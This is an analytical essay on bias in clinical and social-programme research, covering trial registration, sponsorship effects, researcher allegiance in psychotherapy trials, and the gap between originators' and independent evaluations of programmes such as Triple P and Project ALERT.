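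*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that the average time to posting results exceeded the one-year limit.

Enforcement has been light. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, wrote in an undated paper that the FDA had issued only five notices of noncompliance and had never fined anyone, although the notices had usually worked. The FDA has since issued more, including letters in October 2026 to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

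### Whether registration changed results

Evidence that registration matters comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

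Choosing the main outcome after seeing the results may help explain the earlier trials' success. Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose afterwards, about half of the later trials might have looked successful, much as the earlier ones did.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. Placebo comparisons were about equally common in both periods (60% and 64%), so tougher rival treatments don't explain the decline. Publication bias is unlikely, since nearly all trials of this size are published. Earlier trials more often measured surrogate outcomes such as blood pressure or artery width, but among the trials they list with clinical outcomes such as death or heart attack, the success rate also fell, from roughly 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

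They could not rule out every other explanation, and they say their study does not establish causation. Routine heart care improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Null results are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) reports significant benefits on the main outcome in only 33 of 120.

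Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, so many were well under way before registration became standard. Registration could still have committed their authors to an outcome before the results were known, but Kaplan and Irvin recorded only whether it came before publication, when the results might already have been known. Since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000.

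Oostrom's comparison avoids some of these problems because it follows the same pairs of psychiatric drugs over time. In the full data, the sponsorship effect equalled about half of a drug's average lead. The effect was significantly smaller in trials published after 2005. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Registered and unregistered trials of the same drugs were similar in size, length, dose and patients.

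The registered trials came about ten years later than the unregistered ones, when the drugs were older and some patents had expired, so their makers may have had less to gain from a good result. The sponsorship effect also fell gradually and kept falling after the 2007 law on reporting results, while journals and researchers were becoming more open in other ways. A sharp drop in mid-2005, only in the trials that the new rule covered, would have been stronger evidence that registration reduced the effect. A comparison of similar trials from the same years would be better still, if only some were under a registration rule and researchers had not chosen whether to register.

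The two studies also concern different problems. Oostrom used the same standard measures of efficacy for every trial, whichever outcome its authors had emphasised, so any benefit from registration there would come mainly from fewer hidden trials. Nearly all the heart trials were published, so any benefit there would come from fewer switched outcomes. Because auditors have not found more switching in company-funded trials, registration could probably reduce the sponsorship effect more by exposing hidden trials than by preventing switching.

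### Registered reports

With registration alone, journals still decide whether to publish a study after the results are known. In a registered report, a journal sends the research question and methods to reviewers before the researchers collect any data. If the editors accept the plan, they commit to publishing the study whatever it finds, provided the researchers follow it. The researchers then have little reason to switch outcomes.

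Reviewers can also challenge choices that registration does not restrict. A psychiatrist reviewing Lilly's plan could have objected to 12 mg of risperidone before any patient took it, whereas Janssen objected after the trial was over. But a company still chooses the question and which of its trials to submit in this form. It might also be unwilling to let outside reviewers, some of whom may advise its competitors, delay or redesign an expensive trial.

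## Comparisons of psychotherapies by researchers who prefer one of them

Researchers who test a psychotherapy often invented it, trained in it or teach it. In 2015 Elena Dragioti and colleagues found signs of researcher allegiance in 793 (66%) of 1,198 randomised psychotherapy trials, but only 25 trials disclosed it, as Maddox and Berle (2024) report in *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy*.

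A researcher's preference can also affect treatment more easily in a therapy trial than in a drug trial. A tablet contains the same dose whoever prescribes it, but the quality of a therapy depends on the therapist, who always knows which therapy the patient is getting. A therapy's originators often train the therapists in a trial and supervise their sessions. Without meaning to, they may train the therapists delivering their own therapy more thoroughly, pick more motivated therapists for it, or care less about whether the other therapists follow their manual.

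### How raters judge a researcher's allegiance

Few researchers state a preference, so reviewers have to infer it. Most use reprint analysis, in which raters look for signs of allegiance in the published paper. Others read the authors' earlier publications, ask colleagues who know them, or ask the authors, who may not recognise their own allegiance or want to admit it. Zimmerman (*Allegiance Association or Bias?*, 2021) searched the web for signs of allegiance to avoid relying on the text of the studies.

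Some reviewers simply record whether allegiance is present. Maddox and Berle used a finer scale, which scores each treatment in a trial separately.

| Points | Sign |
|---|---|
| +1 | An author developed the treatment or argues for it |
| +1 | In addition, the authors supervised the therapists or acted as therapists themselves, or the therapists had extensive training in the treatment |
| +1 | Its therapists received more training or supervision than those giving the other treatment |
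| +1 | Its patients received more face-to-face time |
| −1 | The supervisor was not a recognised expert in the treatment |
| −1 | The researchers removed or reordered parts of the manual in a way that should weaken the treatment |
| −1 | The researchers barred therapists from doing things that any reasonable therapist would do, to the treatment's detriment |

Reviewers then subtract one treatment's allegiance score from the other's. Suppose an author invented therapy A, supervised its therapists and gave them extra training, while therapy B's therapists had a supervisor with no expertise in it. Therapy A scores 3 and therapy B scores −1, so the difference is 4.

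Only the first item on the scale comes close to recording a belief. Most of the others record how each therapy was treated in the trial. A team with no preference might give therapy A more sessions because A's manual requires them. Those sessions might improve A's results, but they would count as allegiance on the scale.

Reprint analysis can also be circular, because authors often write the paper after they know the results. Suppose a neutral team compares therapies A and B, A happens to win, and the team then writes an introduction praising A. Raters will find an allegiance to A that matches the result but had no part in producing it. Hiding the results from the raters doesn't solve this, since the results have already influenced the introduction. Facts such as who invented a therapy are safer evidence of allegiance, because the outcome of a trial cannot change them.

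In 1985 Jeffrey Berman and two colleagues compared signs of allegiance in researchers' current papers with signs in their previous publications and found no significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but the previous publications may have followed earlier favourable results. Documents written before a trial would be better evidence. Yoder and colleagues announced plans in 2019 to rate allegiance from grant applications, but according to Maddox and Berle they had not published their findings by 2024.

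### Why estimates range from 7% to 69% of the variance

The best-known estimate of the link between allegiance and outcome comes from *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues, 1999), a review of 29 treatment comparisons. The review measured researchers' allegiance from the published studies (reprint analysis), from ratings by colleagues who knew them, and from their ratings of themselves. The last two measures were new and agreed only moderately with each other, but each of the three correlated with which treatment did better. Together, the three measures explained 69% of the variance in outcomes.

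The figure covers 29 comparisons, and the variance is in how far one treatment outperformed the other in each comparison, not in how much patients improved. The 2010 journal editorial *allegiance revisited* calls the paper a classic and gives the figure as if it applied to comparative studies of psychological therapies in general.

A much larger body of evidence gives a lower figure. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) pooled 30 meta-analyses that had each estimated the association between allegiance and outcome, and controlled for trials that appeared in more than one. The average correlation was 0.262 (p = 0.002), and the association held across different treatments, patient groups and ways of rating allegiance. Squaring the correlation shows that allegiance is associated with about 7% of the variance in outcomes.

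Comparing explained variance exaggerates the difference between the two findings, because explained variance is the square of the correlation. The 69% figure is about ten times Munder's, but it corresponds to a correlation of 0.83, which is about three times Munder's 0.262. For example, reviewers might rank many comparisons of therapies A and B by how strongly the researchers favoured A. With a correlation of 0.83 and bell-shaped data, about 81% of the comparisons in the top half of that ranking would also be in the top half for A's results, compared with 19% of those in the bottom half. With a correlation of 0.262, the shares would be 58% and 42%.

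That is still a large gap, and chance does not easily explain it. Three sets of random ratings would explain about 11% of the variance among 29 comparisons, but the standard correction for this only lowers the 69% to about 65%. Even with so few comparisons, a rough confidence interval is 44% to 84%.

Combining three ratings probably accounts for some of the difference. A single rating based on a short published paper is a noisy measure of what a researcher believes, and noise weakens a correlation, so Munder and colleagues' average may be too low. The 69% may also be too high, because researchers and their colleagues can rate allegiance in a published trial only after its results are known. A researcher whose preferred therapy did worse may have become less enthusiastic about it since, and a colleague may infer enthusiasm from a success.

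The range of allegiance matters too. If every researcher in a set of trials prefers the same therapy about equally, allegiance cannot explain why their results differ, however much it influenced them. When the spread of allegiance shrinks to a fraction *u* of its former size, and nothing else changes, a correlation *r* becomes:

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Halving the spread would reduce the correlation from 0.83 to 0.60, and the variance explained from 69% to 36%. A narrower spread in the later reviews could explain part of the gap, but it would have to be less than a fifth as wide to explain all of it.

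Some percentages refer only to the variation in true effects and leave out the variation that arises by chance because trials are small. Dragioti and colleagues cite a 2008 meta-analysis of treatments for childhood disorders in which allegiance explained up to 100% of the variation in true effects. If the true effects hardly vary, allegiance can explain all of that variation and still make little difference to the results.

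Munder and colleagues' estimate is the better guide to the literature as a whole because it draws on far more trials. An association of this size can still matter because the differences between therapies are also usually small. Suppose therapy A's lead over therapy B varies across trials with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the effect size scale. A's lead would then be about 0.21 larger in trials by researchers who favour A by one standard deviation than in trials by researchers who favour B by the same amount. That could be enough to change which therapy appears better.

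Reviewers of this literature may themselves favour the hypothesis that allegiance biases results. Munder and colleagues tested for this and found that the size of the association between allegiance and outcome differed with reviewers' belief in the hypothesis. Munder had argued for the hypothesis in earlier work and had no obvious reason to look for this result. Reviewers choose which trials to include and often rate allegiance themselves, so they have some of the same opportunities for bias as the researchers they study. If believers reported larger associations, as one would expect, they may have raised the average, although sceptics may have lowered it.

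### Larger effects when the originator takes part

Luborsky's review compared treatments with each other. Dragioti and colleagues asked whether a therapy does better against a control condition, such as a waiting list or usual care, when an author of the trial has an allegiance to that therapy. Within each of 30 Cochrane meta-analyses, which included 240 trials in total, they compared trials with an allegiant author to those without one. Two raters judged allegiance from each paper's introduction, methods and references without seeing its results, and agreed on 216 of the 240 trials.

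The ratio of odds ratios was 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66). Odds ratios above 1 mean benefit here, so therapies looked better in trials by allegiant researchers. If 30% of patients recover without therapy and the odds ratio for therapy is 2.0 in trials by neutral researchers, about 46% would recover with therapy in those trials and 53% in trials by allegiant researchers. Dragioti and colleagues describe the difference as an inflation of about 30%, which is the increase in the odds ratio. In this example, the increase in recovery due to therapy is about 40% larger in the allegiant trials, at 23 percentage points instead of 16.

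Nejstgaard and colleagues made a similar comparison of trials at risk of influence from a commercial funder. Their ratio of 0.88 becomes 1.14 (1.03 to 1.27) when inverted to match Dragioti's. The estimate for allegiance is larger, but the intervals overlap so much that the two effects could be equal.

Results also varied considerably across the 30 meta-analyses behind the average. Therapies did better in the allegiant trials in 18 of them, significantly so in four, and worse in the other 12, significantly so in two. Nine more meta-analyses could not contribute because every trial in them had an allegiant author. This method therefore cannot assess a therapy that only its supporters have tested, and the same problem arises with drugs tested only by their makers.

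| Author's role in the allegiant trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists | 2.39 (1.15 to 4.99) | 6 |
| Developed the therapy | 1.36 (1.07 to 1.72) | 30 |
| Weaker signs, such as training or supervision alone | 0.64 (0.31 to 1.30) | 8 |

A ratio of 2.39 is large. By the usual conversion, it is equivalent to an effect size of almost 0.5, compared with 0.15 for the overall ratio of 1.31. It fits the idea that allegiance matters most when a therapy's originator also controls how therapists deliver it. But it comes from six meta-analyses, and chance could explain the difference between 2.39 and 1.36. Training or supervising therapists without having invented the therapy was not associated with better results. The excess also appeared only in trials that had not checked how faithfully therapists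 delivered the treatment, which is relevant to whether bias or skill caused it.

For cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which aims to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, the ratio was only 1.07 (0.85 to 1.34). This estimate is fairly precise because most of the meta-analyses concerned CBT. The ratio was 1.44 (1.01 to 2.05) for supportive therapy or counselling, based on three meta-analyses, and 2.35 (1.10 to 4.99) for the remaining therapies, including family and psychodynamic therapy, based on five.

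Dragioti and colleagues suggest that CBT researchers have become more experienced and design better trials. This fits a 1995 reanalysis of cognitive therapy for depression by Gaffan and colleagues. Maddox and Berle report that in this reanalysis, allegiance predicted about half of the variation in results in trials from before 1987 but had no strong effect in later ones. The comparison may also work poorly for CBT, because the therapy is now so widely taught that many authors without visible signs of allegiance probably trained in it and believe in it too. If so, the "non-allegiant" trials are partly allegiant, and the ratio will be close to 1 whether or not allegiance affects results.

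### Reviews that found no clear allegiance effect

Maddox and Berle studied cognitive processing therapy, which Patricia Resick developed in the late 1980s for post-traumatic stress disorder. They found 20 randomised trials with 3,036 participants. In the 17 trials that compared the therapy with another active treatment or usual care, it outperformed the comparison treatment by an average effect size of 0.25. Researchers' allegiance to cognitive processing therapy scored an average of 0.88 points higher than their allegiance to the comparison treatment.

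Maddox and Berle found that the therapy's advantage rose by 0.07 with each extra point of researcher allegiance, but this increase was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.19). It remained non-significant when they scored allegiance in other ways. They conclude that there is no evidence of allegiance bias in this literature, and that this gives confidence that the benefit comes from the therapy itself.

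The data do not justify much confidence. With a slope of 0.07 per point, an average allegiance difference of 0.88 points would account for about 0.06 of the therapy's lead of 0.25. With a slope at the top of the interval, it would account for 0.17, or about two-thirds. A rough conversion of the slope gives a correlation between 0.25 and 0.3, close to the average in Munder's overview. The two studies' estimates of the association may therefore be similar in size, even though one study reports a robust effect and the other reports none.

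The reviews differ mainly in statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. If the true correlation between allegiance and outcome is 0.262, a review of 17 trials has only about a 17% chance of finding it significant, and about 110 trials would be needed for an 80% chance. If the spread of allegiance were half as wide, the correlation would fall to about 0.13 and the required number would rise above 400, which is more comparative trials than any single therapy is likely to have.

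An association between allegiance and outcome is hard to detect in trials of cognitive processing therapy because the recorded allegiance scores covered a narrow range, from 0 to 4 for cognitive processing therapy and from −1 to 3 for the comparison treatments. Maddox and Berle scored an item as zero whenever a paper gave too little information, and few papers fully described how supervision differed between treatments. Some apparently neutral trials may therefore have had strongly allegiant researchers who reported little about training. However, studies using the same scale had found associations in other fields. Goldberg and Tucker used it in 2020 and found that mindfulness-based therapies had no advantage over other evidence-based treatments when researchers had no allegiance or a balanced one.

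*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 studies of humanistic therapy, a family of approaches emphasising empathy and the patient's own experience. In most of these studies, the researchers had an allegiance against humanistic therapy. Many had used it as a control for another therapy, often CBT. The studies came from an evaluation by a German scientific board, which had decided that humanistic therapy did not meet its criteria for an evidence-based treatment. Therapists in Germany cannot claim reimbursement for it.

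Schünemann and colleagues rated allegiance among researchers, therapists, trainers and supervisors, then compared studies that showed allegiance against humanistic therapy with all the others. The table shows how much better the rival therapies did than humanistic therapy, in standard deviations, as implied by the paper's regressions. A negative number means that humanistic therapy did better.

| Outcome | Studies | Rivals' lead with allegiance against humanistic therapy | Rivals' lead with no or unclear allegiance against it | p-value of the difference |
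|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms at end of treatment | 47 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Symptoms at follow-up | 30 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Interpersonal problems | 9 | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.002 |
| General functioning | 12 | 0.28 | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| Quality of life | 8 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The difference was significant for two of the five outcomes, but not for the main one, symptoms at the end of treatment. Schünemann and colleagues report no clear evidence that allegiance affects outcomes, which is a reasonable reading of the significance tests. With five tests, a cautious reviewer would want a p-value below 0.01, and only the result for interpersonal problems, from nine studies, is that low.

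Yet all five estimates are in the direction an allegiance effect would produce. On the main outcome, the advantage of rival therapies over humanistic therapy was less than half as large in the studies without clear allegiance against humanistic therapy. The interval for that difference extends from 0.43 in the expected direction to 0.06 in the opposite direction, so it includes both no effect and a large one. Many of the same trials contributed to several outcomes, so the agreement between outcomes is weaker support than it appears. Percentages of variance can also mislead. In the quality-of-life analysis, allegiance explained 87% of the variation between trials, but the association was not significant.

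Two features of the review could have hidden an allegiance effect. The comparison group combined studies that had no allegiance against humanistic therapy with studies whose allegiance was unclear, some of which may have had such an allegiance. The board had also set fairly high methodological standards, and an earlier meta-analysis of 79 comparisons, *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, had found the association weaker in trials with better methods.

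Allegiance is also hard to separate from the quality of the therapy in these studies. Only about half of the humanistic treatments counted as bona fide, meaning roughly that trained therapists delivered an established form of the therapy. Whether a treatment was bona fide was associated with allegiance. A researcher who prefers CBT may choose a weak version of humanistic therapy as the control, and adjusting statistically for quality could then remove part of the allegiance effect that reviewers are trying to measure.

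In *Is there an allegiance bias on the efficacy of systemic therapy?*, Braus, Flückiger and Gräfenkämper (2026) studied trials of systemic therapy, which treats a person's symptoms in the context of family and other relationships. Allegiance mattered in trials with children and adolescents, but in trials with adults the important factor was the risk of bias in the trial's methods. They used a three-level meta-regression, which suits trials that report many outcomes because it separates chance error in each result, differences between results from the same trial, and differences between trials. A trial with ten questionnaires therefore does not count as ten independent trials.

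*Who determines the outcome?*, a related meta-analysis by some of the same researchers, found that systemic therapy's average advantage over other psychosocial treatments for children and adolescents was 0.16 across 44 trials. That is smaller than the 0.21 in the earlier example of how far allegiance might shift a comparison, so even a moderate allegiance effect could account for much of that advantage.

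Two German societies for systemic therapy helped fund the wider review project, according to Witten/Herdecke University's *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis on Systemic Therapy (SystRev-ST)*. The finding that researchers' preferences may have influenced the evidence for systemic therapy is somewhat more credible because those societies would not have hoped for it. Braus and colleagues call for replication. The difference between age groups needs it most, since reviewers who divide trials into groups will sometimes find an association in only one of them by chance.

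## Whether proponents do better through bias or skill

A therapy's originators may get better results because they bias their trials or because they deliver the therapy better than others do. Criminologists have argued about this most openly, over programmes meant to keep young people away from crime, drugs and bullying. These programmes are usually lessons or parent training, so, like psychotherapy, they depend on the staff who deliver them. In 2005 Anthony Petrosino and Haluk Soydan found large effects on reoffending when originators tested their own crime-reduction programmes, and none when independent researchers tested them.

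In *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, the criminologist Manuel Eisner (2009) contrasted two explanations for why programme originators get better results. On the "high fidelity view", they make sure that staff deliver the programme properly. On the "cynical view", their stake in the programme's success biases how they run, analyse and report the trial. Eisner claimed only that the evidence could not rule out the cynical view. If it is right, nobody can tell how well a programme works without knowing the size of the bias, and research money may go to the fields with the most biased results instead of the most promising ones.

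Eisner illustrated the problem with four programmes.

| Programme | What it offers | Originators' results | Independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting Youth | Group sessions for teenagers at high risk of drug use | Favourable | More harmful behaviour |
| Triple P | Training for parents in managing children's behaviour | Favourable | Much smaller effects |
| Olweus | A school programme against bullying | Favourable | Much smaller effects |
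| Project ALERT | School lessons against drug use | Fewer pupils started smoking or using cannabis, but no effect on drinking | No effect on substance use |

These are examples, not a representative sample. Eisner acknowledged that many other programmes had done well in independent trials.

### What each view predicts

| Situation | If bias is the cause | If skill is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Independent teams get good training and deliver the programme faithfully | Their results stay below the originators' | Their results rise to the originators' level |
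| Delivery varies within an independent trial | Better delivery need not help | Participants who get better delivery benefit more |
| Trials use stronger methods, such as blinded assessors | The originators' advantage shrinks | The advantage remains |
| Outsiders reanalyse the originators' data | The benefit shrinks, if the bias was in the analysis | The benefit remains |

Bias and skill can both affect the same trial. *Ethical Challenges in Promoting the Implementation of Preventive Interventions*, a task force report from the Society for Prevention Research, notes that scientists who both create and evaluate a programme can help other sites deliver it faithfully. But if they gain money or status when the programme spreads, they may also overstate its effects or play down negative findings.

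Whether bias or skill explains proponents' better results, a town council deciding whether to buy a programme should expect roughly what independent studies found, unless it can also buy the originators' training and supervision. Researchers need to know the cause, because better training would close the gap between proponents' and independent results only if skill explains it.

### Whether better delivery improves results

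The originator of the Nurse–Family Partnership, in which nurses visit low-income mothers at home, replied to Eisner with evidence for the high fidelity view. Programmes that monitored their own delivery had effects three times as large as those that did not. A review of more than 500 studies found effects two to three times as large when staff delivered a programme well. Kumpfer, Scheier and Brown (2018) similarly connect failed replications of family programmes with the move from tightly controlled trials to looser delivery by independent agencies.

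Both defences come from originators (Kumpfer created the Strengthening Families Program), who have a reason to prefer this explanation. It may still be right, but the comparisons behind it are not randomised. A well-run school will probably deliver a programme well, and its pupils may improve more for other reasons. If originators monitor delivery more often than other researchers do, the comparisons also mix the effect of good delivery with that of the originators' involvement.

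Reconnecting Youth is the clearest case against the high fidelity view. Independent evaluators found that the programme increased harmful behaviour, and that the harm grew as fidelity improved. If the programme had a real benefit that poor delivery reduced, results should have improved with fidelity. The programme may cause harm by putting high-risk teenagers in groups, where they can encourage one another's harmful behaviour.

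The originators' favourable result for Reconnecting Youth came from a study without random assignment. More teenagers refused to take part in the programme group than in the control group, so those who stayed in the programme were probably more willing to change than the controls. This biased the result, but the originators' stake in the programme may not have been the reason, since researchers with nothing to gain also run weak studies.

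The evidence on Project ALERT is less clear. The independent trial followed 1,649 seventh-grade pupils in eight Pennsylvania middle schools through the two-year programme and for a year afterwards. Outside adults, some with teenage helpers, taught the lessons, whereas classroom teachers had done so in the original trials. The programme had no effect on substance use or on the attitudes and skills through which it was supposed to work, and pupils did no better where the quality of delivery was higher.

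The same evaluators later found that the programme did reduce smoking and cannabis use when the adults teaching it were more conscientious, sociable and confident. The Nurse–Family Partnership's originator cited this as a reason to study delivery more closely. The finding is weaker evidence than the first analysis, because the evaluators looked for it after a null result and had many traits they could test. Even if it is real, it concerns the instructors' personalities, which the originators' training may not change.

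Eisner and Nagin tested the high fidelity view more directly with data on Triple P. They kept only the parents who had completed all four units of the course and matched them with parents in the control group on 54 characteristics. The course had no consistent effect on five aspects of parenting or on five kinds of problem behaviour in children, no matter which of three informants described the child.

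Poor attendance therefore does not explain the null result. Parents who finish a course are usually more motivated than average, and any motivation the matching missed should have made the course look better. But attendance is only one part of fidelity. A parent can finish a badly taught course, so the test does not show how much the instructors' skill mattered.

### Reanalysing and re-sorting the Triple P evidence

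When an outsider reanalyses a trial's data, the families and staff are the same, so differences in delivery cannot explain a different conclusion. In *What Evidence for Prevention?*, Eisner (2007) reanalysed data from ESSKI, a Swiss trial that randomly assigned 84 school classes, with 1,423 children, to a self-help version of Triple P, a school course in life skills, both, or neither. The trial's research team had announced that children in the programmes were less aggressive and hyperactive, felt healthier and smoked less.

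Eisner used the averages in the team's own reports to compare each programme group's change with the control group's, from the start to five months after the programmes ended. Of the 27 comparisons, 15 favoured the control group, 10 favoured the programmes and 2 were level. The average effect size was −0.04, slightly in the control group's favour. Two differences were statistically significant, one in each direction, which is about what chance would produce. The reports gave no baseline figures for smoking, so Eisner could not check the claim about smoking.

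Eisner suspected that the team had misread its statistics. The team had tested for differences between groups, for change over time, and for an interaction between the two. Only the interaction shows whether children in the programmes changed more than the others. Children change as they get older even without a programme, so a significant change over time is not evidence that the programme works.

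In this case, a favourable verdict seems to have come entirely from the analysis. It is less clear that a stake in Triple P caused the mistake, since independent researchers also misread statistics.

In *Innovation, research integrity, and change*, Wilson, Marryat and Thompson compared published Triple P trials that had an author with a financial interest in the programme to those that did not. The median effect size for children's behaviour was 0.553 in the 34 trials with such an author. In the five trials without one, the effects were −0.229, −0.048, 0, 0.117 and 0.755, a median of zero. Five trials are very few, but a rank test on all 39 values gives a p-value of about 0.02, so chance is not a good explanation.

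The two groups of trials differed in what they tested. Two of the five independent trials used a brief version of Triple P for primary care, and another offered the programme to families in general, most of whom have few problems to reduce. Only two of the other 34 trials found a negative effect, and they also tested a brief primary care version and a programme for all families. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of what to test. That choice probably does not explain the whole gap, because two trials of brief discussion groups by authors with a financial interest reported effects of 0.75 and 1.15.

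Matthew Sanders, who created Triple P, reached a different conclusion with colleagues in 2014. Their meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.525 on children's behaviour. Trials with the originator's involvement had modestly better results, but the difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for other features of the trials. They counted a trial as independent if the originator had no part in it, not even as a consultant, so a trial by other people who earn money from Triple P could qualify.

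Sanders and colleagues also included many unpublished studies. Wilson and colleagues warn that reviewers may miss unpublished work by researchers they don't know, and so could leave out some of the less favourable results.

Other reviewers have struggled with the same definitions. *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization*, a large review of anti-bullying programmes, could seldom identify who stood to gain financially, so it instead looked for evaluators who had created the programme or had evaluated it before. Eisner and a colleague found larger effects for family programmes when the evaluators probably had a conflict of interest, but the difference was not significant, according to *Effectiveness of a universal health-promoting parenting program*.

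### Evaluators who may want a programme to fail

Two criminologists who had tested restorative justice meetings, in which offenders meet their victims, objected that Eisner was looking for bias in only one direction. They argued that an independent evaluator may enjoy exposing a popular programme, or expect a negative result to attract more attention. Their example was a 1974 experiment on police patrols in Kansas City, which became famous for finding that patrols made no difference to crime. Robbery had fallen substantially where there were more patrols, but with only 15 patrol areas the experiment was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. A later trial in 110 high-crime places found that more patrols did reduce crime.

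They also offered their own trials as a counterexample. In the four Australian trials they analysed themselves, the meetings had no effect on reconvictions, on average. In eight trials that independent evaluators analysed, the average effect size was 0.19 in favour of the meetings (interval 0.09 to 0.29).

This shows that originators don't always report better results, but it is a poor test for bias. In Australia the meetings replaced prosecution, whereas in the independent trials they were mostly added to the usual process. The evaluation of the seven British trials was also not entirely independent, because one of the two criminologists suggested that the evaluators count reconvictions instead of reconvicted offenders. That additional analysis produced the significant result, a 27% fall.

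The critics of Triple P have interests too. Eisner co-authored the one trial, of the five independent ones, with an effect of exactly zero. Wilson and colleagues disclose that grants for evaluating parenting programmes, including Triple P, paid part of their salaries. These interests are weaker than owning a share in the programme, since an evaluator gets paid whatever the result. But an evaluator who has already published a null result has a reputation to defend, much as an originator does.

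### Tests in psychotherapy

Psychotherapy researchers have also disagreed about what causes the allegiance effect. In *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research*, Leykin and DeRubeis (2009) argued that an association between allegiance and outcome is not in itself evidence of bias, because researchers may prefer a therapy because they have seen evidence that it works. This could explain the correlation of about 0.26 across the literature.

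In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested this question using therapies that seem to work equally well. Across 29 comparisons between trauma-focused therapies for post-traumatic stress disorder, from 20 studies, researchers' allegiance still explained 12% of the variance in results, a correlation of about 0.35.

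This is good evidence that true superiority isn't the whole explanation, provided the therapies are equivalent. The practical effect may be small, because the results varied little. If one therapy's lead over another had a standard deviation of 0.2 across the comparisons, a researcher whose allegiance was one standard deviation stronger would find a lead only about 0.07 larger.

The test also does not rule out two other explanations. Researchers may deliver their own therapy more skilfully. Munder and colleagues also rated allegiance from the research reports, which may have favoured a therapy because it had done better in the study.

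An earlier meta-analysis by some of the same researchers, *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, examined how researchers' preferences might influence their results. It covered 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder and rated the quality of their methods. The ratings included whether patients were randomly assigned, how researchers assessed outcomes, how many patients each therapist treated, and whether the two therapies were evenly matched.

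Allegiance was more strongly associated with outcome in the weaker studies. Bias would explain this, but so could skill, because some of the quality ratings measured whether the two therapies got equal treatment. Equal treatment removes some of the advantage of skill along with some of the bias. Dragioti and colleagues found that therapies did better under allegiant authors only in trials that had not checked the delivery of treatment, but this finding is similarly difficult to interpret. Checks may prevent therapists from neglecting the rival therapy, or careful researchers may be less biased.

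The meta-analysis also found that differences in the therapies' "conceptual quality" partly explained the association. Researchers tended to compare their preferred therapy with a less developed rival, which did worse. They may have wanted a weak opponent, or may not have known how to design a good version of an unfamiliar therapy. Either way, the trial is unfair to the rival, and an impartial analysis will not fix that. Machine-learning researchers can do something similar by tuning their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with.

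### Therapists who deliver both treatments

Some trials have the same therapists deliver both therapies so that neither gets a more talented team. Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2013), in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*, found 39 such trials. This design holds a therapist's general warmth and experience constant, but not the therapist's belief in each treatment or skill at it. In one trial for chronic post-traumatic stress disorder, the researchers acknowledged that all the therapists were trained in CBT and had to deliver a comparison therapy they considered ineffective.

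Only one of the 39 trials measured which therapy the therapists preferred. Five more tried to recruit therapists without a strong preference, and 26 did not mention therapists' preferences. About two-thirds did not report how much training the therapists had in each therapy. Most trials checked that therapists followed the manual, and only one found a problem, but a therapist can follow a manual without much conviction.

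Researchers' allegiance still predicted the results when the same therapists delivered both treatments. Falkenström and colleagues rated allegiance to each therapy from 0 to 3, and each extra point in a therapy's favour was associated with a 0.10 increase in its effect size (interval 0.05 to 0.15). Differences in general talent between two teams of therapists cannot explain this, but real differences between the treatments might, because the comparison was often supportive therapy or relaxation, which many researchers include as a deliberately modest control.

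Falkenström and colleagues planned to test whether researchers' allegiance mattered less when a trial controlled for therapists' preferences. They could not, because the researchers in all six trials with such controls showed no preference between the therapies. In the other trials, the favoured therapy averaged 2.1 points more than its rival. The researchers with the most reason to worry about their therapists' preferences had not dealt with them, so none of these trials shows what happens when a researcher with a strong preference uses neutral therapists.

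### Education programmes and violence-risk instruments

Originators also report better results in education. *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of research on school programmes. Evaluations that originators had conducted or commissioned showed substantially larger average effects than independent ones. The paper also reported evidence that this was not simply because the originators' programmes were better.

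A developer who pays an outside team to evaluate a programme may have no part in the analysis, but can still help schools deliver the programme and may be able to keep a disappointing report from being published. Skill and publication bias could therefore both contribute to the gap, even if every published analysis is sound.

Independent evaluators may also test a programme too early. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Do EEF trials meet the new ‘gold standard’?*, 23 of 27 trials took place in the first year that schools used a programme, although a very different way of teaching may take up to three years to establish. Longer trials would show whether results improve with practice, as the high fidelity view predicts. Two of the foundation's evaluations fell through because the originator would not agree to independent evaluation.

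Instruments for predicting violence are a useful comparison because they leave much less room for skilful delivery than therapy does. An assessor scores a prisoner or patient on a fixed list of items, such as age and previous offences, and researchers later check who reoffended. The assessor's enthusiasm for the instrument cannot make an offender more predictable the way a therapist's enthusiasm might help a patient recover.

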